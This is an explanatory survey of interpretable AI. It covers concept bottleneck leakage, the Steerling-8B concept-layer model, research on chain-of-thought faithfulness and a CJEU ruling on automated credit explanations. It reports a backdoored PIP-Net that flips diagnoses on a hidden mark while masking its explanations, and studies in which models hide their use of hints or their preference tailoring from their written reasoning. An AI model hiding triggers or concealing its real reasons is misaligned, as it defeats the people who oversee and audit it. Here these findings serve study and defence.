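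A strict bottleneck can also make a model much less accurate if the list of features is incomplete. For this reason, *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues against treating all leakage as a fault. In the finch example, the network can separate the species only through leakage. A developer who noticed the leakage could add "bright red wing" as a feature, and the explanation would then give the real reason. Mahinpei and colleagues similarly suggest treating a gap between rounded and unrounded values as a sign that experts should revise the list.

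Some designs represent each feature with a list of numbers instead of a single number. This can improve accuracy but leaves more room for hidden information, as *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs by how much more the estimated features revealed about the answer than the true features did. The standard bottleneck scored 0.052, and the design with lists scored 0.098.

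The model with the lowest leakage score in that comparison, 0.002, predicts the answer from the image and not from its named features. Hardly anything leaked through the features because the prediction did not depend on them. Choosing by leakage score alone would therefore favor the model whose named features explain the least, so a leakage test has to include a check that the prediction depends on the features.

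*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) used two tests for leakage on collections of small everyday images and found no sign of it in the paper's own model. One test shuffled the concepts so that their values no longer matched their meanings. A model that relies on those meanings should then do no better than chance. A "label-free" model, which generates its concepts automatically to avoid paying people for labels, leaked strongly. Developers who use such models therefore have more reason to check what the named features stand for.

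### Disputing an identification

Suppose a wildlife agency halts a building project because a network has identified a protected woodpecker in a photograph, and the builder disputes this.

If the agency uses ProtoPNet, the builder sees a patch of the photograph next to a woodpecker's wing from the training data. The builder can object if the patch shows a branch. But if it shows a wing, the builder cannot tell from the pictures whether the match depends on the wing's pattern or on how the camera compressed the file. The agency could test this by saving the photograph at several levels of compression and running the network on each copy.

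A concept bottleneck model reports the features it identified, such as "red crown: yes", so the builder can contest them. If the crown in the photograph is grey, the agency can correct that feature and recalculate the answer in front of both sides. Before relying on the new answer, the agency should also run the model with every feature rounded to yes or no, to check whether the result depends on leakage.

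Both checks assume that the supplier of the network is honest. Baniecki and Biecek trained PIP-Net to classify skin lesions as benign or malignant, then trained it to switch its answer whenever a small mark appeared in a corner of the image. In one version, the mark changed 91% of the predictions, while accuracy on unmarked images stayed at about 87.5%. To hide the mark's effect, the training also kept the explanation for a marked image close to the one for the unmarked image. Baniecki and Biecek expect such tampering to be easier to detect in a concept bottleneck, because people can compare the named features with the image.

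PIP-Net uses the examples it displays to calculate its answer, but a doctor could still think they changed a diagnosis when the cause was a mark in the corner of the image.

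## Steerling-8B, a language model that predicts through named concepts

The bird network needed only 112 named features, which people had labelled by hand. A general language model writes about cooking, case law and code, so it needs far more concepts than people could label across its training text. The company Guide Labs used other language models to do the labelling, and released the resulting model, Steerling-8B, in February 2026. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) describes it as the first model that can trace any output to its prompt, to understandable concepts and to its training data.

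Steerling-8B has 8 billion parameters (numbers set during training) and a library of over 33,000 labelled concepts. Every prediction passes through a layer that divides it among concepts. Madsen and colleagues published the technical report in June 2026. Guide Labs also released the trained model, so outsiders can repeat many of the tests.

### How the model fills in a blank

Most language models write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, from left to right. Steerling-8B instead starts with a block of 64 blanks, called masks. It predicts a token for each blank, fills in the one whose prediction has the highest confidence, and repeats this until the block is full.

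For each position, the model's 32 layers produce a hidden state, a list of 4,096 numbers that summarises the token and its context. The model also stores a list of 4,096 numbers for every token in its vocabulary. It scores a vocabulary token by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. This score is the token's logit, and tokens with higher logits are more likely to appear. Guide Labs placed the concept layer between the hidden state and this final scoring step.

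### Building the concept library

To build the library, Guide Labs cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages. A language model tagged each passage with words and phrases, which gave about 14 million different tags. Software grouped similar tags, and a language model discarded incoherent groups, named the rest and merged near-duplicates. The final list has 33,732 labels. Most are topics, but about 80 describe tone and 38 cover references to demographic groups. A smaller model then assigned these labels to about 11 billion passages of training text.

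Madsen and colleagues tested whether people recognised the concepts. Nine people saw lists of words typical of passages with a given label, without seeing the label. They judged the words to be a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and incoherent in 17%. In a second test of 34 concepts, people rated how well different names fitted the words. The library's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people.

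This is good evidence that the names suit the text, but it does not show that the variables inside Steerling-8B match those names. The labels on individual passages were also rather loose. On passages outside its training data, the labelling model chose concepts that another language model rated 2.94 out of 5 for relevance on average, where 2 means the concept is weakly present and 3 means moderately present.

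### Splitting a logit into concepts

The concept layer gives each labelled, or "known", concept an activation between 0 and 1. It multiplies the activation by a list of numbers that belongs to the concept, and adds up the results for all known concepts. It does the same for 101,196 "unknown" concepts, which the model forms during training without labels. Whatever remains of the hidden state is the residual:

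h = k̂ + û + ε

Here h is the hidden state, k̂ the known part, û the unknown part and ε the residual. If W is the list of numbers for a token y, the token's logit splits in the same way:

logit(y) = k̂·W + û·W + ε·W

The dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding the results. In the finished model, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts contribute to each logit.

In a made-up example, each hidden state has only two numbers, and the current one is (2, 1). The list for "ballot" is (2, 1) and the list for "recipe" is (−1, 2).

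| Part | Share of the hidden state | Adds to "ballot" | Adds to "recipe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "State elections" (known): 0.9 × (2, 0.5) | (1.8, 0.45) | +4.05 | −0.90 |
| "Cookery" (known): 0.1 × (−1, 1) | (−0.1, 0.1) | −0.10 | +0.30 |
| One unknown concept: 0.4 × (0.5, 0.5) | (0.2, 0.2) | +0.60 | +0.20 |
| Residual | (0.1, 0.25) | +0.45 | +0.40 |
| Total | (2, 1) | 5.00 | 0.00 |

The "state elections" row adds 1.8 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 = 4.05 to "ballot". If these were the only two tokens, the model would give "ballot" a probability of 99.3%.

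Only differences between logits affect a prediction, since adding 3 to every token's logit would change nothing. Subtracting the "recipe" column from the "ballot" column therefore shows why the model preferred "ballot". "State elections" accounts for 4.95 of the 5-point difference. Steerling-8B's standard explanation instead ranks concepts by how much they add to the logits of the chosen tokens, summed over a passage. A concept that raises every token's logit equally could rank high without affecting the choice.

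### The four training losses

A loss measures how far a model is from what its trainers want, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce it. Steerling-8B's main training used four, with equal weights:

- The language-modelling loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the token behind a mask.
- The concept loss compares the activations with the labels. A label covers a whole passage, so the program calculates the probability that the concept occurs at one or more of the masked tokens. If three tokens have activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, this is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1, or about 0.93.
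- The reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to reproduce what is left of the hidden state after subtracting the correctly labelled known concepts. This makes the residual smaller.
- The independence loss penalises correlation between the known and unknown parts, so that they do not duplicate each other.

The developers also randomly blanked out some of the residual during training, to discourage the model from relying on it. To limit concept leakage, they replaced the model's own activations with the correct labels, all the time at first and then half the time. They eventually stopped because the model has no labels to use when it writes new text.

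### Tracing an output to the prompt and to training text

Steerling-8B uses a method called integrated gradients to find which words in the prompt mattered. The method starts with a mask in place of a word and moves in small steps from the mask to the word. At each step it measures how strongly the output's logit responds, and it combines these measurements into a score for the word.

This method also works on opaque models, and Madsen and colleagues include it among the post-hoc methods they criticise. Steerling-8B gives it a better starting point, a masked word. Most language models are never trained to represent a missing word, but masks appeared throughout Steerling-8B's training. The steps between the mask and the real word are less like its training text, which contained masks and real words but no blends of the two. An auditor can get a more direct answer by masking the word, running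 the model again and comparing the logits.

To find training text related to a passage of output, the program averages the passage's hidden states. A small network converts the average into the format of a separate model, which indexed the 11 billion training passages, and the program retrieves the closest matches. In its announcement, Guide Labs describes this as tracing an output to the training data that drove it. Madsen and colleagues claim only that the retrieved text resembles the output, and say they do not estimate whether it caused the output.

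The search also does not meet their own requirement that similarity reflect how the model itself represents text, because the index comes from another model. It can still help someone check a claim against a source or look for copied wording. But if thousands of web pages repeat a false claim, the search may return five of them, and removing those five would probably not have changed the output.

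### The cost in capability

Madsen and colleagues trained two kinds of language model, one that writes from left to right and one that fills in blanks, each with and without the concept layer. The models had between 10 million and 5 billion parameters, not counting the concept layer. The researchers then measured how quickly the language-modelling loss fell as they increased compute, the amount of calculation used in training. Their fitted curves imply these reductions in loss for ten times as much compute:

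| Kind of model | Without the concept layer | With the concept layer |
|---|---|---|
| Writes from left to right | 12.9% | 14.9% |
| Fills in blanks | 11.5% | 15.3% |

Models with the layer appear to improve faster with scale, but partly because the smallest ones start at a disadvantage. The library is the same size in every model, so the layer takes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model and only 4% in Steerling-8B. The results therefore suggest that the performance lost by adding the layer does not grow with scale, but not that the layer makes a model better.

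Madsen and colleagues describe their experiments as spanning a factor of 1,000 in compute, but the budgets they list differ by a factor of 17 for models without the layer and 31 for models with it. Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much compute as the largest of these budgets. Its loss was 2.72, fairly close to the 2.61 that the researchers predicted from the small models. They did not compare Steerling-8B with a model of the same size trained on the same data without the layer, so the layer's effect on loss at that size is an estimate.

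They instead compared Steerling-8B with models from other organisations, which had used 2 to 16 times more compute. The table shows average benchmark scores before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests:

| Model | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
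| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not compared |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The two columns use different sets of tests. Before instruction tuning, Steerling-8B scored about 11% below the average of the other models, which fits the paper's claim of roughly 10%. After instruction tuning, it scored 26% below the average, and most people use instruction-tuned models.

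Some of the gap is unrelated to concepts. Steerling-8B had less compute, and its developers masked too much of the text late in training, which damaged its general knowledge. A further round of training raised its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 29.8% to 46.4%. The other models date from 2023 to 2025, so the comparison cannot show how much a concept layer would reduce performance in the much stronger models of late 2026.

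### Four measures of interpretability

Madsen and colleagues measured the concept layer after the main training, after the further round and after instruction tuning:

| Measure | Better if | Main training | Further training | Instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | Lower | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Concept contribution | Higher | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
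| Known concept alignment (1 to 5) | Higher | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

The concept loss is very low but hard to interpret, because it averages over all 33,732 labels, almost all of which are absent from any given passage. In the test of the labelling model, passages had about eight labels each. A model that gave every concept the same probability, 8 in 33,732, would score about 0.002 on such a passage without detecting anything. The AUC of 0.962 on unseen passages, reported in the announcement, is better evidence that the model detects concepts.

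Concept contribution is the share of a logit that comes from the concept layer rather than the residual, measured in absolute values. For "ballot" in the example, the known (labelled) concepts add 3.95, the unknown concept 0.60 and the residual 0.45, so the concept contribution is 4.55 / 5.00, or 91%. If the known and unknown amounts were swapped, it would still be 91%, but only 12% of the logit would come from known concepts.

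A contribution of 0.893 therefore does not mean that people can read 89% of a prediction. The four losses train only the sum of the unknown part, so they don't give any individual unknown concept a meaning. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* shows a sample of 50 of these concepts. The company also argues against post-hoc methods on the grounds that there are infinitely many ways to decompose a model's activations and no ground truth that favours one of them. The same difficulty applies to naming the unknown concepts. A buyer needs the share for known concepts alone to judge whether the model meets the coverage condition.

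To measure known concept alignment, a program finds the tokens that each concept promotes most, and a language model rates how well they fit the concept's name. A rating of 3 means some fit and many do not, and 4 means most fit. The average of 3.81 is encouraging, but individual concepts may still have misleading names. The rating is also a weak test for leakage, because a variable can promote all the right words and still carry other information.

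The independence loss rose by 85% during instruction tuning, which indicates more overlap between the known and unknown parts. If unknown concepts also carry information about elections, suppressing "state elections" will not remove all of that information. CB-LLM, another language model with labelled concepts and an unlabelled channel, uses a different safeguard, an adversarial training step to remove information about the labelled concepts from the unlabelled channel (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*).

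### Whether the named concepts affect the output

The nativeness condition requires the named variables to take part in the computation. Whether Steerling-8B meets this condition is less clear than the equation suggests. The residual is defined as whatever the concepts leave over, so the three parts always add up to the original hidden state. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix.

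If the layer had given "state elections" an activation of 0.2 instead of 0.9, the concept would have added 0.90 to the logit for "ballot" instead of 4.05. The residual's contribution would have grown by 3.15, and the logit would still have been 5.00. A wrong activation in Steerling-8B therefore changes the explanation but not the prediction, unless somebody removes the residual or holds it constant, whereas a wrong estimate of a feature in the bird network could change the predicted species.

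Gao and colleagues count a design as intrinsically interpretable if changing its interpretable parts directly alters the output. They include designs with an unlabelled side channel, but note that the side channel improves performance while making the explanation match the computation less closely.

Steerling-8B satisfies the agreement condition for edits to its final step, when somebody edits a concept and holds the residual fixed. Setting "state elections" to zero would then lower the logit for "ballot" by exactly 4.05, as the explanation predicts. This agreement does not extend to changes in the prompt, because the 32 layers would then compute a new hidden state and new activations. Those layers are opaque, so the explanation can show that "state elections" was active but not why.

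A forum post titled *Steerling-8B* similarly argues that training activations to match labels could make a model appear interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The post compares this to "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the same signals that people use to inspect its reasoning. The author based this argument on the release announcement and asked for corrections.

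The worry is reasonable because the labels describe what a passage is about, and a model could learn to report the topic accurately while relying on something else to predict its next word. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* argues more generally that probes, which are small programs that look for information inside a trained model, can find information that the model never uses. Guide Labs says that its own design, by contrast, "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts", but that description is too strong for a layer with a residual and three times as many unknown concepts as known ones.

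The company's experiments answer the forum post's criticism better. When the company removed the residual from the trained model, scores on several benchmarks changed only slightly, so the known and unknown concepts together carry most of what the model needs for those tasks. But when Madsen and colleagues trained a smaller model without a residual from the start, it did clearly worse, scoring about 31% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, compared with 36% for a similar model with a residual. Removing the unknown concepts as well would address the criticism more directly, by showing how much the model can do with labelled concepts alone.

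### Steering the model with a concept

Further evidence comes from steering, which means strengthening or suppressing a concept while the model writes. To strengthen a concept, the program adds the concept's list of numbers to the hidden state in several later layers. The split of the logit cannot predict the full effect, because the change passes through the opaque part of the network.

Madsen and colleagues tested steering on 72 randomly chosen concepts. A language model rated each text from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept and for its quality:

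| Method | Concept | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| No steering, after main training | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Concept described in the prompt, after main training | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Steering, after main training | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| Steering, after further training | 1.25 | 1.06 |

Steering affects what the model writes, which is evidence that the concepts are more than labels. At first, about a third of the less common concepts never became active at any steering strength because the model had not been trained with such changes, so the validity condition was not met. The developers then added four short training phases in which they injected concepts, and steering improved. Describing the concept in the prompt produced better-written text than steering did, but the developers tested this only on the earlier version.

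Subtracting a concept about publishing to suppress it lowered the logits of publishing words but raised those of unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints", whose vectors point in the opposite direction from the concept's. Steerling-8B therefore subtracts only from the logits of tokens that the concept promotes.

Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) proposes correcting harmful outputs by finding the concepts and training documents linked to them, then suppressing those concepts. Its example is a prompt that leads the model to write instructions for explosive devices. After suppression, an auditor should try many differently worded prompts, because the same information may also be in the unknown concepts or the residual.

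### Backpack models and sparse models

Gao and colleagues review other ways to build interpretable language models. Researchers have tested most of these methods only at small or moderate scale. Two of the methods make different parts of the computation readable.

For each word, a Backpack language model stores several lists of numbers called sense vectors, which represent different aspects of the word's meaning. These vectors do not change with context. To make each prediction, a network gives every sense vector in the text a weight of zero or more, and the model adds up the weighted vectors to produce its output. As in Steerling-8B, a person can see what each part contributes, but an opaque network decides how much of each part to use. The sense vectors have no names, so somebody has to work out what each one means from the words it makes more likely. Adding fixed meanings together may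 also fail when words change each other's meaning.

Weight-sparse transformers are trained with most of their parameters forced to be zero throughout, so each part of the network connects to only a few others. A researcher can then trace a behaviour through a small circuit, which can reveal intermediate steps that Steerling-8B's concept layer does not explain. But the parts of the circuit have no names, and a part may still have several unrelated meanings. These models also run inefficiently on current hardware, lose some capability and are difficult to scale up.

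An auditor who suspects that a company's Steerling-8B model writes weaker job references for women can check whether any of the 38 demographic labels contributed to a reference. A large contribution would be a reason to investigate, but zero contribution would not rule out bias, because information about sex could have leaked into another concept or remained in the unlabelled parts.

With a Backpack model, the auditor could look for a sense vector of "nurse" or "engineer" that promotes "she" or "he". Changing that vector would affect every text that uses the word, so the auditor could measure the effect across many references. With a weight-sparse model, the auditor could look for a circuit that runs from the candidate's first name to the words of praise. Such a circuit would show how the bias arises, but the model would have to be small enough to trace.

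In all three cases, the auditor should also change the candidate's name from Daniel to Maria, keep everything else the same, and compare many pairs of references. This test works on an opaque model too. It can show whether the name makes a difference, and the built-in explanation can then help the auditor find which part of the model is responsible.

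## The written reasoning of language models as an explanation

Steerling-8B explains a prediction with concept names and numbers. Many other language models write out their reasoning before they answer, in ordinary sentences that are much easier to read. Researchers call this text a chain of thought.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model finding the perimeter of a right triangle with shorter sides of 5 and 12 cm. The model writes that it needs the third side, that 5² + 12² = 169, that the square root of 169 is 13, and that the three sides add up to 30 cm.

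A language model's chain of thought is a built-in explanation only if the written steps helped produce the answer, and researchers have to test whether they did. The model writes the steps while working on the problem, and each word becomes part of the input for the next, so writing down an intermediate result can help it reach the answer. But nothing in an ordinary language model forces the written steps to match the computation behind them, whereas programmers design the trace of a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent to record the beliefs and plans that the agent used.

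Written reasoning can be useful for some purposes even if it doesn't show how the model found its answer. For example, anyone can check the arithmetic in a solution to a triangle problem. But a convincing argument that a loan applicant earns too little does not show why the model recommended refusing the loan.

### Four requirements for a faithful chain of thought

Barez and colleagues set four requirements:

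- Causal relevance: each step should matter to the answer. In one test, researchers deleted "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's reasoning about the square root of 144. The model still answered 12, so that step had little effect.
- Causal dependence: the answer must come from the stated reasoning. Suppose someone adds the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" to the triangle question. If the model answers 32 without mentioning the added line, its written steps are not the real reason for the answer.
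- Completeness: the text must include every important cause. A medical model fails if it lists symptoms but leaves out an accidental pattern in its training data that also affected the diagnosis.
- Soundness: the steps should follow proper standards, such as logic or law. A model fails if it calculates the triangle's third side as 16 and then uses 13 without correcting itself.

The text has to describe only the important causes and how they relate, not every internal calculation. Barez and colleagues are less clear about whether the reasoning must be sound. They say soundness is not strictly required, because a model can reason badly, but they also include it among four requirements that they call jointly necessary. A text that accurately reported a model's bad reasoning would be very useful to an investigator, so it would be odd to call that text unfaithful.

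### Early tests

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions, preceded by examples in which the correct answer was always in the same position. The models often picked that position for the new question, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. In their written reasoning, the models argued for the option they chose and never mentioned the pattern.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues added hints to the questions they gave language models, such as a line giving the answer as C. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%.

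*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examined the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model combined stored patterns, such as one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, with features that calculated the sum. When asked how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. The model gave this description after answering, so it was not a chain of thought, but it shows that a model can describe a correct method other than the one it used.

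Barez and colleagues suggest that such mismatches arise because these models do many calculations in parallel, while a written account can follow only one line of reasoning at a time. Most of the evidence for this comes from smaller models.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) used ordinary questions because planted hints are artificial. Models were asked "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" Some systematically answered yes to both and wrote a plausible argument each time. The rate was as high as 13% for models in public use, but only 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with written reasoning. Both models often failed to mention planted hints in their reasoning, so a good result on one test is weak evidence about another.

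### Results from 2026

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the hint test on 12 models whose parameters are public. The share of cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method predicted this share better than model size did. The share also varied by type of hint, and was only 35.5% for hints that relied on consistency with an earlier answer.

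A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. A person who sees only the answer would usually not learn about the hint. The exact rates are uncertain because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

A model that works as an agent gets much of its information from files and emails rather than from the user's question. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether the source of the information affects what the model writes. In one of their scenarios, a county board votes on resettling Afghan refugees, and the model learns whether the user is liberal or conservative from either the user's message or the output of a tool, such as a program that fetches emails.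 The information is either a plain summary or raw material from which the model has to infer the preference.

The researchers looked at answers that matched the preference and checked whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer. All 15 models stated this less often when they had to infer the preference, and less often when it came through a tool than when it was in the user's message. This second difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Instructing models to name their sources narrowed it for seven of them. For the Qwen 3.5 models, this was mostly because they stated the decision less often when the preference was in the user's message.

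Another language model graded the texts. A second grader found more of these statements for every model, but the main pattern was the same. Some answers may also have matched the preference by coincidence. To reduce this problem, Gema and colleagues counted only cases in which the model did not commit to a side when it was not given the information.

### A survey of 1,000 papers

Barez and colleagues also examined how often researchers treat chain of thought as an explanation. They collected the 1,000 most recent papers, up to June 2025, that mentioned it in the abstract and had at least eight pages. GPT-4o read extracts from each paper and assigned one of five levels:

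| Level | How the paper treats chain of thought |
|---|---|
| 0 | Makes no claim that it explains the model |
| 1 | Mentions such a benefit only in passing |
| 2 | Shows the text to people as an explanation, but nothing else depends on it |
| 3 | Uses a method that works only if the text reflects the model's computation |
| 4 | Relies on the text for a claim about safety or readiness for use |

Levels 3 and 4 together contained 21.7% of the papers, and level 2 contained another 15.2%. The share in levels 3 and 4 was higher for medicine (14 of 35 papers) and autonomous robots (14 of 37), and it did not decline over the period.

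The 21.7% may be much too high. One researcher classified 100 of the papers without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and disagreed with its decision to put 10 of them in the top two levels. If the sample was typical, GPT-4o put about 22 of the 100 in those levels, so the researcher disputed nearly half of them. Most of the disputed papers used chain of thought as part of a method without claiming that it explained anything. Such a method might still work better if the text were faithful, so the right figure depends partly on what counts as relying on faithfulness.

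An earlier version of the paper, *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), reported 24.4% overall and 63% for autonomous systems. The new version reports 38% for autonomous robots, so the figures for single fields are especially unstable. The survey is reasonable evidence that the practice is common in research, but it did not examine products in use.

### Incomplete explanations

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that hint tests confuse an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. A short text has to leave things out, and the steps it includes may still have helped produce the answer.

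They first repeated the hint test on three small models and found that at least 80% of the reasoning texts did not mention the hint. They then applied two other tests to these texts. One replaced the whole text with three dots, the other trained the model to forget a single reasoning step, and both checked whether the answer changed. For one model, at least half of the texts to which the second test could be applied passed it. The results varied a lot between models and between the two tests.

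Zaman and Srivastava also generated 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of several responses would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this chance reached almost 90% with 16 responses for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. For hints hidden in metadata or marked with black squares, extra responses made little difference.

The 90% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a loan applicant normally receives one explanation, not 16. If each response had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 would do so would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%.

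However, the argument does show that the rest of the text can still be relevant when the hint is missing. A professor's opinion could change the arguments a model writes, which could then change its answer. Zaman and Srivastava found that part of a hint's influence could pass in this way through text that never mentioned it. Such text can give a true reason and still omit another that the reader needs, like the bank's explanation for the applicant with no job and a low income.

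### When a model needs the text

A model can use a hint like "the answer is C" without writing anything down, but if using the hint takes several steps of calculation, the model may need to write them out.

*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this with difficult mathematics questions and clues of varying complexity. METR examined 21,272 runs in which the model could not have used the clue without written reasoning. Only three runs plausibly had text that both left out the main steps and did not mention the clue.

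This result uses a relaxed definition of faithfulness. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. METR counts this as faithful because the text shows the calculation, even though it misstates where the numbers came from. When METR required the text to mention the clue, models were not reliably faithful even with complex clues. Someone investigating whether a model had used a leaked answer would need the stricter definition.

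Newer models show a similar pattern. Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5, on questions they could usually answer correctly. When given a simple hint toward a wrong answer, GPT-5.5 chose that answer without mentioning the hint 38 percentage points more often than it chose the same answer when given no hint. With complex hints, the increase was at most 5 points for any model.

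The tasks that require written reasoning differ from model to model. Most of the models needed it to multiply large numbers, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did not. Ward, Gould and colleagues found in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the length of tasks that models can complete without a chain of thought has doubled roughly every year. The protection that comes from models needing to write out their reasoning may therefore shrink as they improve. In Dhoot and Hao's tests, models usually wrote out their use of a hint even when they could have used it silently, but developers can't assume that future models will do the same.

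When written reasoning improves a model's performance, the content of that reasoning may not be the cause. Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which adding meaningless dots let models solve problems they had failed, apparently because the extra text allowed them to do more computation. To show that a particular step mattered, a researcher still has to change it and see what happens to the answer.

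### Training models to describe their own computation

Developers can also train a model to describe its own computations accurately. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran experiments on a model and used the results as training examples. For instance, they removed "Hint: B" from a question, recorded whether the model's answer changed and what the new answer was, and trained a copy of the model to predict both.

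They trained other copies to predict the effect of changing the model's internal activity, and to describe its features, or patterns of internal activity. If a feature is active for Tokyo, New York and Paris, a good description is "city names". Another language model graded the descriptions of features in Llama-3.1-8B against reference descriptions:

| Method | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Trained copy of Llama-3.1-8B | 76 |
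| Trained Qwen3-8B, from another developer | 70 |
| Trained Llama-3.1-70B, a larger model, with help converting the smaller model's numbers | 74 |
| Reusing the description of the most similar feature in the training data | 59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without this training | 40 |

Two close relatives of Llama-3.1-8B scored 77, so models with similar internals share the advantage. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that such results follow from the architecture, because a model already works with its own internal representations, while another model must learn to translate them. On this view, the results are not evidence of introspection in the psychological sense. An auditor may not need the model to introspect, as long as its descriptions are accurate.

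These descriptions are post-hoc explanations because a separately trained copy produces them. The copy also learns from the results of other interpretability methods, so it may learn their mistakes.

Some evidence suggests that this kind of training does more than teach a model to repeat its examples. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) found that models trained on a fixed set of explanations described their own changed behaviour better than those explanations did.

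*Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) lists other self-descriptions that researchers train or prompt models to give, including which of two requests a model would refuse and how often it answers mathematics questions correctly. People can check these claims by sending the model both requests or a set of mathematics questions. If a model that was given a hint reports that it would have chosen A without it, a tester can remove the hint and run the model again.

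## A refused phone contract and the legal right to an explanation

People who apply for credit usually can't rerun the model that assesses them, as a researcher testing a language model can, so they depend on what the law requires the company to tell them.

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract that would have cost 10 euros a month. The company relied on an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her attempt to find out why led to a judgment by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), on what people can demand to know about such decisions.

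### The dispute

The woman, called CK in the judgment, went to Austria's data protection authority, which enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, and the authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK this information. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret exempted it from telling her more than it already had.

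In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against Dun & Bradstreet. The company had sent CK a score and told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". The court found that this did not let her understand how the company had reached the score. The ruling was final, but the company told her nothing more. Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that she had received enough information, and CK challenged that decision in another court.

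More seriously, the second court noticed that the information CK had received, including the score, showed very good credit standing, although the check for the phone company had rated her as unable to pay even 10 euros a month. The court saw clear signs that the credit-scoring company had given her false information, and reasoned that the right to an explanation would be useless if nobody could verify what companies said.

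The court asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert's minimum list had four items:

- the personal data behind each factor in the score, such as CK's date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value, such as an age band

To let CK check this information, the expert also wanted a list of the scores the company had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. If the disclosed formula did not reproduce those scores, it could not be the one the company had used. However, testing this would require other people's personal data.

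### What the CJEU decided

The CJEU held that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to reach the result. The company must make the explanation concise and easy to understand, so it can't just send a complex formula or describe every step of the calculation. It also can't use the complexity of its calculation as a reason not to explain it.

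The words "actually applied" matter in CK's case because an accurate account of the equal-weighting score would not help her if the phone company had acted on a different assessment. The CJEU therefore held that, if the two results differed, Dun & Bradstreet must explain how it had reached the one behind the refusal.

The CJEU suggested that the Austrian court could accept an explanation of how far a change in CK's data would have changed the result, rather than adopting the expert's list. This is an option for national courts, not a requirement. CK's right to check that the data are correct comes from another part of the same GDPR article, which entitles people to see the data a company holds about them.

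A company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the affected person may see. A judge could therefore examine a secret formula, such as the one behind COMPAS, even if the person being scored could not. The CJEU also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access when access would compromise a trade secret.

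CK did not receive an explanation from the judgment, because the CJEU interprets EU law and leaves the national court to decide the dispute. By the time of the judgment, more than five years had passed since the ruling in her favour.

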